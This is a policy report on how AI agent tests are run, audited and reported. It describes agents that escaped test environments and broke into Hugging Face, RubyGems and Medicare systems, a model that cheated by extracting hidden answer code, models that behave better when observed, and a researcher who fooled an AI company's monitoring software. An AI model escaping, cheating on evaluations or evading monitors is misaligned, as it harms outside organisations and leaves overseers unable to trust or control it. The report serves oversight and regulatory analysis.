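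The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each of the three companies' families did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of all. Stronger models have come out since, so the best ones would probably score above 0.89 now. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.95 for agent tasks, compared with 0.83 overall, which suggests that tests of agents may be especially easy to recognise.

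These scores measure whether a model can tell the difference when asked, not whether it thinks about the question unprompted or acts on the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. Other research has found that some models behave better when they believe somebody is observing them. The effect evidently varies between models and tests, so a regulator can't discount every result by the same amount.

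A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and could distinguish test prompts from real ones by the internal activity of each. This check requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

The problem has already affected at least one pre-release assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. That decision was honest, but a law requiring a completed assessment before release would have to specify whether the developer must then wait, find another evaluator or add safeguards because the result is missing.

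Li and colleagues recommend that developers report, alongside a test's results, how easily models can distinguish the test from real work. This requirement would add little work and wouldn't commit a legislature to any particular test. A clean result would then count for more if the test was hard to recognise than if it was obvious.

### Abilities that are harder to measure

Evaluations are also falling behind the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR estimates how long a task would take a skilled person and then finds the longest tasks that models can complete. This works well for programming, where a computer can often check the answer, but less well for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where people may disagree about the result or wait months to see it.

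METR therefore also added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

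The same difficulty affects safety tests. A computer can easily check whether an agent has retrieved a hidden file from a simulated network, but people have to read the logs to decide whether it used poor judgement on the way, and they may disagree. If a law accepts only results that a computer can score, developers will measure task completion precisely and leave out the agent's judgement, which is harder to assess.

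Cheating makes even checkable test results less reliable. METR found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Evaluators can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, so two honest evaluators could publish quite different scores from the same logs. A rule that requires a score should therefore also require evaluators to explain how they treated cheating.

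### Fixed tests, technical standards or a duty to justify

A legislature could write a list of tests into law. Companies would know what to do, officials could easily check whether they had done it, and the public could compare agents. But agents could come to recognise the tests on a fixed public list. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of established benchmarks among the cues by which models recognise a test, along with rigid formatting and the context of the task. A test that every developer had to run for years would become very easy to recognise. A fixed list would also suit some agents badly, since a simulated attack on a company network is a poor test of an agent that manages patients' appointments.

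A technical body could update its standards without waiting for a new statute, and it could keep some tests secret. But it would have to work fast, because METR's original measurements showed the length of tasks that models can complete doubling about every four months. At that rate, if the body revised a standard once a year, models could complete tasks about eight times as long by the next revision. The international network of testing institutes isn't close to that speed, since it still has no agreed best practice for agents.

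Alternatively, the law could let each developer choose its test conditions and require it to justify them, as the EU's code largely does. This works best for new products, because a developer that adds a tool or starts selling teams of agents has to explain why its old tests are still adequate. However, it works only if the regulator has people who can recognise a poor explanation. Companies could also choose such different conditions that nobody could compare their results.

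Requirements that protect outsiders belong in the law itself, because they don't depend on an agreed way to measure an agent's abilities and will still make sense when the current benchmarks are obsolete. Developers should have to check that a test is isolated before it starts, monitor the agents and name somebody who can stop the run. A technical body is better placed to set the numbers, such as how many runs a given risk requires or how many tokens each agent gets. The developer should choose the tools, accounts and team size, and justify those choices, because they depend so much on the product.

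For example, a company that sells a booking agent to families might reasonably test it with simulated payment accounts and a few real travel websites that have agreed to take part. If the company tested only one agent at a time, it would have to explain why, because several family members could easily send their own agents to change the same booking.

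## Who should audit the tests

Somebody has to judge whether the booking company's explanation is good enough and whether it ran the tests it describes. The candidates are the company's own audit staff, outside evaluators it invites, accredited private auditors and a government body. A good auditor is independent of the company, has access to the evidence, understands it, has enough staff to review it and can publish an unwelcome result. None had all of these qualities in late 2026.

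| | Independence | Access | Skill | Capacity | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own audit staff | Low | The best, including live systems | High | As much as managers will pay for | None without the company's consent |
| Evaluators the company invites | Good on money, weaker on future access | Whatever the company grants | High | Small teams | Usually, after the company's redactions |
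| Accredited private auditors | Depends on who hires them | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Good on controls, unproven on agents | Could grow fairly quickly | In Illinois, the company must publish a redacted report from 2028 |
| A government body | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | By agreement in the US and UK, by law in the EU | High, but in few people | Small | The government decides |

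### Auditors on the company's payroll

A company's own auditors can watch a test while it runs and question the engineer who set it up. They are likely to be the only people there if an agent starts attacking an internal service overnight. But they can't publish what they find, and their managers want to release the model.

A company's own testers may also share their colleagues' blind spots. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking the software that monitors the company's own agents, and METR says this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A real model would have found this much harder, because the monitors would also have read its reasoning. Still, Anthropic's staff had presumably tested the monitors already,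 and an outsider found vulnerabilities they had missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company invites outside assessors for a similar reason, to protect itself against "self-confirmation".

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best test so far of evaluators who work by invitation. OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR took no fee, in line with its policy, but the team used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

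OpenAI limited the scope to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs during training in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The company's own investigation, its planned remedies and the effectiveness of its safeguards were out of scope.

The inquiry could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had dealt with them competently. An audit would have covered both. METR's earlier post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that the organisation "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

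METR published a list of what outside investigators need the day before it agreed to these terms, and the team at OpenAI got about half of what was on it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list.

| What METR said investigators need | What the team got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
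| Complete transcripts | About 285 at first, and about 1,300 by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| The ability to search the training data | No; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

Having more transcripts mattered a lot. On the first two visits, the team worked from transcripts OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It got nearly all the relevant records only on the third visit, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" then. The team would have published a less accurate account if OpenAI hadn't invited it back. To its credit, OpenAI did so twice, though no law required it to give the team any access.

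Three people couldn't read all the material in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out, and they worried that it described the agents in the transcripts too charitably. Using a model from another company would have been safer, though OpenAI might not have wanted a rival's model to read its transcripts.

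OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. The team's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They were free to describe the terms of the inquiry, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out. Disclosing redactions is far better than making them silently, because readers at least know where the gaps are.

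The investigators wrote in a footnote that METR's work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". They were concerned that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they acknowledged that this concern "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

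The team disclosed this worry, whereas most organisations in its position would have had the same worry and kept quiet. It would be unfair to read the disclosure as an admission that the team softened its findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI. But a reader can't tell which judgement calls the worry affected, and OpenAI had also suggested changes to the report's emphasis and tone, some of which the team made.

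*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) praises the three researchers and credits OpenAI for calling them in, but objects that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Cotra doesn't seem to disagree. She wrote that people shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

### A review that didn't wait for an accident

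METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a plan made in advance. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used the models. METR studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR's report focuses on "rogue deployments", groups of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. According to The Decoder, the report also documented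 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they broke out of test environments.

The warning has held up well, but the reassurance has held up less well because it depended on a company actively looking. When an alert went off at OpenAI in June, the staff on call let the run continue.

METR argues that regular reviews of a whole company are more promising than assessing each model at its public release, at least for the risk that agents act against their developers' wishes. The summer's events support this, since a review tied to releases would not have covered the prototype. But periodic reviews leave gaps. METR's review covered February and March, and OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems a week before METR published it. The review also included only companies that had agreed to take part.

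In autumn 2026, both leading American developers offered outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

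Better access for evaluators doesn't automatically give the public better evidence. METR's evaluators saw a great deal for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers how much those conclusions relied on the redacted evidence.

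Anthropic has a respectable reason for the redactions, since a safety report that taught rivals how to build stronger models faster would defeat its purpose. But the redactions also force readers to trust METR instead of checking its reasoning, so METR's independence matters more as its access improves.

### How choosing and paying distorts an audit

A developer that chooses its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one, even if it never asks for leniency. If one audit firm finds serious faults in a third of the companies it examines and an equally competent firm almost never does, the strict firm will lose clients, and other firms will notice. Standards can fall this way without anyone lying or taking a bribe. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

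The White House accord and the Illinois law both let the company choose its auditor. METR avoids the worst of the resulting conflict of interest because it is funded by donations. It acknowledges that it accepts free access and tokens from the companies it studies, and it has a policy on conflicts of interest.

A company can offer or withhold jobs as well as money. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, an independence standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members evaluate AI systems. One question in the standard is whether the people working on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

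Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators on METR's assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job at the time, and the checklist still recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, so it didn't conceal them, but the standard's question missed a conflict it should have caught. Scientific journals ask about past interests as well as present ones. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

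A conflict can also make an evaluator too harsh. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't disqualify the firm because of it. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Evaluators may also have personal ties to the developers they assess. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation had ended. Christiano has also worked at OpenAI and at the US government's testing centre. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that former employees of the developers are well suited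 to evaluating models, and they have a point. The field is so small that a rule excluding everyone with a past connection would exclude many of the people who can do the work. It would be more practical to require evaluators to declare recent jobs, job offers and family ties, and to keep those with a current interest out of the final judgement.

### Could ordinary audit firms do it?

Large audit and consulting firms have far more staff than METR, and they could hire more. Anthropic already uses Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A big firm with hundreds of other clients can also afford to lose one AI company as a client. But a consultancy that earns money by installing a developer's products has its own conflict of interest, possibly a larger one than METR's.

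The harder problem is skill in evaluating AI systems. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" and don't measure, for example, how often a model creates security holes in software. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

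Accreditation is the usual way to deal with doubts about auditors' skill. An official body checks an auditor's competence, methods and conflicts of interest before the auditor can take on work, and can withdraw accreditation later. This should work reasonably well for the parts of an audit that resemble existing security audits. An accredited firm could check whether the logs are complete, whether the test machines are cut off from the internet and whether somebody responded to the last ten alerts. Those checks might have caught Anthropic's misconfigured machines and OpenAI's habit of letting runs continue.

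Accreditation would work less well for judging whether an agent is safe than for checking controls, because the accrediting body would need an agreed method to examine candidates on. Accrediting people too early could even do harm by officially endorsing whichever methods were common that year. Legislators could start with accreditation for checking controls and leave assessing the models to specialists for now.

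### Government testers and their political masters

A government body doesn't depend on developers for business, and its staff can see classified intelligence about threats. But it needs a budget and some protection from whichever government is in power, and the American centre, CAISI, is short of both.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes a centre with no permanent leader and $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report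 in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. But the centre would report to a White House that has publicly praised the companies for policing themselves and may not welcome evidence that they haven't.

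The public can't check whether the findings are changing, because the centre has stopped publishing them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June *Wall Street Journal* report that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on models while they implemented Trump's executive order. In August, Congress started asking about the pause. The centre's technical staff have an excellent reputation, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to them.

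The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but few people to use them. When its power to fine began in August 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models employed 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. If the strictest duties apply to 5 to 15 companies, as the code's drafters expected, the unit had between two and seven people for each company. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several parties warned the Commission that the office's resources didn't match its tasks.

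The office no longer has to wait for a company's consent to inspect a model, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos, but this right is of limited use when its team is too busy to carry out inspections.

The UK's institute looks like the strongest of the government bodies. It is well funded, and it has published results that embarrassed developers, as well as results that embarrassed the institute itself after its own cyber tests went wrong in July. But it has no legal right to access the models, so it depends on good relations with the companies, much as METR does.

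### How aviation divides the work

Aviation regulators faced the same shortage of experts long ago. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. A company such as Boeing pays these employees, but they apply the FAA's rules and answer to the FAA for that work.

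The arrangement gives the regulator excellent access and skill at low cost. It also failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given a piece of flight-control software much more power over the aircraft than some of the FAA's specialists realised. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a congressional committee later published, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work reported undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by keeping the system but tightening it. The FAA now has to approve the individuals who do the work, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them.

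A similar arrangement could improve the internal audit teams that the White House accord calls for. A regulator could approve the people in those teams, let them report problems to it directly and punish a company that retaliated. The 737 MAX also shows the danger of delegating so much that the regulator no longer understands the product. An AI regulator would start from a worse position than the FAA, which had decades of experience certifying aircraft before it delegated this much.

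In US aviation, crashes are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and doesn't certify aircraft or fine anyone. The board decides what to examine, can subpoena documents and witnesses, and publishes its findings and recommendations. The manufacturer and the airline usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board's staff lead the investigation and the board decides the probable cause. It can also criticise the FAA, which would be difficult for a branch of the FAA to do.

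The Hugging Face inquiry worked with OpenAI much as the NTSB works with manufacturers, but it lacked the NTSB's powers. An NTSB-style board would have chosen which dates to investigate, so it could have gone back to the first warning signs in May and looked at why OpenAI restarted its tests in July. It could also have demanded all the transcripts on the first day, and it wouldn't have had to worry about whether OpenAI would invite it back.

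This comparison has limits too. The NTSB has around 400 staff and investigates machines whose physics is well understood, whereas an AI investigator has to work out why a model behaved as it did, which even its developer may not know. Formal independence doesn't fully protect a board either, as Trump showed in 2025 when he removed an NTSB member before the member's term ended.

### Changing who picks, who pays and who gets in

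The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this. Factories there used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Between 2009 and 2011, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

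An AI regulator could copy much of Gujarat's approach, but not all of it. A second auditor can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and get a similar number, but two honest evaluators can disagree about an agent. The nearest equivalent to remeasuring would be to have a second team reread a sample of the logs. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. If a regulator had only four or five qualified organisations to choose from, some with ties to the company in question, its assignments would not be very random.

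**Pooled fees** are easier to arrange. Every large developer pays into a fund according to its revenue, and the regulator pays the auditors from it. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $50 billion of combined revenue would raise $50 million, five times CAISSI's annual budget. New York already charges large developers for the office that oversees them. But pooled fees do little if the company still chooses the auditor, because the auditor has to please the company to get the work.

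Rotation limits how close an auditor and a company can become. American law requires the lead partners on a listed company's financial audit to step aside after five years. Five years is a very long time in AI, but changing the auditor every year would waste much of what the last one learned. The METR team needed three visits to understand a single week of activity. The best approach is probably to rotate the people in charge every two or three years and let the organisation stay longer. So few organisations are qualified that forcing companies to change organisations might only pass each company around the same small group.

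To get into OpenAI sooner or see more, the investigators would have needed a legal right of access, which none of these remedies would have given them. The European Commission now has one for the models covered by its rules, and Australia's planned duty to allow independent evaluation could create another. The right should cover roughly what METR listed, including the models themselves and complete transcripts, and the auditor should decide what falls in scope.

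Regulation also has to deal with redactions, since a company that has to admit an auditor may still try to stop it from publishing its findings. Developers do have legitimate secrets, and some details would help attackers. A workable rule might let the company propose redactions, give the regulator the full report and have the regulator settle any dispute. The auditor could always publish its conclusions and state how much of the evidence was left out. METR has already negotiated something close to this last provision with Anthropic, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily and could refuse next time.

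Requiring access matters most for developers that wouldn't volunteer it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave evaluators more access than any law required, and the evaluators have learned a lot from it. A company with more to hide would have chosen a friendlier auditor, or none. Even an investigator with full legal powers has to know that something went wrong, and RubyGems waited four months to find out who had attacked it.

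## What must be reported after an escape, and who is liable

When OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May 2026, the EU and California already had laws on reporting AI incidents. OpenAI did not report the attack to the EU, and California's law probably didn't require a report. Both laws focus on severe harm, but the known escapes were break-ins that physically injured no one.

### What counts as a reportable incident

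The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". The European Commission's online edition gives the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
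- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition doesn't list break-ins, so if an agent copied a company's entire source code, lawyers would have to argue about whether that was serious harm to property. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) considers many of the definition's terms vague. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains them for high-risk systems but doesn't cover the separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

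The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a wider view, which includes "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. The words "related to" clearly cover a hacker who steals a model, but less clearly cover a model that hacks somebody else. The Commission bases this reading partly on developers' duty to reduce systemic risks, which is a good reason to include attacks by a model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. A developer that preferred the narrow definition would probably have to defend it in court, where it might win.

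California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident" and define it identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition covers four events:

- Somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
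- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

An escape that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can therefore qualify only through deception.

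### How long a company has

The AI Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice sets the deadlines, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the American deadlines.

| Rule | Event | First report due within | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Applies to companies that signed |
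| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Applies to companies that signed |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | Applies to companies that signed |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Applies to companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | In force |
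| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The code counts the reporting deadline from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. This is fair to a company that couldn't have known, but it favours one that doesn't look. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover the Medicare break-in from its records, and a company that never searched would never have had a deadline.

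The European report is much more detailed than the one required by American state laws. The first version must cover the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can say that it doesn't know something yet. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

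Suppose the company launches its agent in the EU and three American states on 1 March 2027. At 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March, it learns that the agent, in a further round of testing, has broken into a clinic's appointment system. A patient missed urgent treatment and was injured. If the states accept that the company lost control of its agent, it must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 11 March and to California by 23 March. The code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is 13 March. If other patients are still in imminent danger, the company must alert an appropriate Californian authority by 9 a.m. on 9 March. If it resolves the incident on 31 March, its final European report is due by 30 May.

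If the patient had been treated in time, the three states would probably not be entitled to a report unless the agent had also deceived the company. The AI Office would still expect a report by 13 March.

### The 2026 incidents under each definition

Only the European and Californian duties were in force when the incidents in the table happened. The table does not account for the research exemption, which could remove the European duty. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the act needs updating to cover models still in testing.

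| Incident | Article 3(49) of the AI Act | The Commission's wider reading | "Critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Doubtful. No known death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure; lawyers could argue over harm to property | Probably met, as a serious cyberattack | Disputed. Deception is arguable, and increased catastrophic risk is hard to show |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Probably not met. No known disruption, and no evidence that the agent saw personal information | Arguable. It was a break-in, but perhaps not a "serious" one | Not met on the known facts. No injury, and no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI |
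| Google's Gemini and three companies | Not met on the known facts | Arguable, for the same reason as Medicare | Not met on the known facts. The model treated the credentials it guessed as part of the test |

In July, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the Hugging Face attack fits the deception category. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information, which might count as deceiving the company. But they might also have been using every available means to finish a task, without trying to hide anything. The exclusion for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, since nobody got hurt and the financial damage was limited.

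Later findings help California's case somewhat. The agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so it is easier to argue that they subverted its controls. The state could also argue that a coordinated attack by about 700 agents shows a greater risk of catastrophe, even if this attack caused none. But neither point proves deception. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the states' definition.

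OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office before making its own role public on 21 July. It had connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, so the report came well within the code's five-day limit.

OpenAI's position is weaker in the Medicare case. If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI knew about it by 12 August, the code's deadline for reporting it was 17 August at the latest. OpenAI told the Australian agency on 10 September, and it is not known whether it ever told the AI Office. The act's protection of fundamental rights wouldn't help much, because Article 3(49) refers only to obligations under EU law.

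Fischer and Presta report that in the Gemini case an outside laboratory was running the test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The European and Californian duties fall on the developer, so a laboratory that lost control of somebody else's model would have no duty of its own under either law, although it might be the only organisation with the logs. A new law should at least require evaluators to report a loss of control promptly to the developer and the regulator.

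### The report OpenAI didn't file

A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had not submitted a formal incident report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Both Euractiv and Soares say the AI Act required a report, though Euractiv adds that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

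On the narrow definition, OpenAI has a decent defence. RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days, which isn't irreversible, and the maintainers' extra work is hard to describe as serious harm to property. The defence is weaker on the Commission's wider reading, because the agents ran code on other people's servers and tried to steal API keys. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. It could also rely on the research exemption, since the attack apparently came from a training run. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act weighs against that argument because it calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, but a recital can't override the exemption.

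OpenAI could still be fined even though the attack happened before the European Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The Commission has said it will use that power against companies that were not fully compliant on that date. OpenAI confirmed its role on 11 September, so the code's five-day limit would have run out by 16 September even if the company had known nothing earlier. Euractiv's article appeared on 18 September. If the duty applied, the Commission could pursue OpenAI for its silence in September without relying on the attack in May.

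It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. Euractiv reported that the company hadn't notified the Commission of that incident either, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission says OpenAI has. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI filed late, but the spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived.

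The wiki incident, in which agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant website, was difficult to classify because it wasn't obviously a security breach or serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated it as "misalignment", a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend, but handled the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident. The label mattered because security teams have established procedures for telling outsiders about a break-in.

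OpenAI acknowledged in September that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published its own reporting framework, along with further cases. This was an improvement, but OpenAI can change the framework at any time, and it doesn't bind other companies. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. He wants legislators to expand those laws so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company causes it.

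### Harm done or boundary crossed

A law that requires reports only after harm occurs produces few of them, and officials can usually check whether the harm occurred. But the reports come too late to prevent it, and the government would hear about a billion-dollar disaster anyway. The deception category was presumably meant to give earlier warning. But a company may need a long investigation to find out whether its model deceived anyone, and reports are meant to let officials start asking such questions.

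A law could instead require a report whenever an agent crosses a boundary. The developer would only have to establish that the agent reached a system it shouldn't have, which is much easier to determine from logs than deception or catastrophic risk. Lawmakers would have to choose the boundary carefully, because a rule about leaving the test environment would miss cases like the AISI challenge. It would be better to require a report when an agent enters or attacks somebody else's system without permission, wherever the agent started.

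This still doesn't cover agents that almost escape. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They count "near misses", events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents because these events are so common and informative. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events.

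OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face attack that were near misses, such as the alert in June and the outage that its agents caused in an internal service in July. If a regulator had received reports of these events, it might have asked why OpenAI was restarting its evaluations. Even if it had left the reports unread, the people in charge at OpenAI would have had to put the events together in writing.

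Under the European code, companies report near misses mainly as patterns in the final report on a serious incident, so the AI Office may learn of them only after something worse has happened. A separate duty to report near misses would need a sensible rule for counting them. About 1,200 agents were communicating in OpenAI's July test, and a separate report for each would be useless. A developer could instead report each common cause once and update the report if the problem continued, much as the code already lets companies combine similar serious incidents.

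Companies can also exploit the wording of the threshold to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that responded to vague requirements by denying that defects existed or affected safety. They also cite research on state data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. A developer might similarly abuse the American exclusion for tests "designed to elicit" deception by describing the purpose of its tests broadly enough.

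Arnold and Llerena would require a short report for a much wider range of events and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They suggest including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as hacking, and security failures. An agency would update the list as people learned which events mattered. This approach seems right for AI agents, although the agency would need the confidence to remove events as well as add them.

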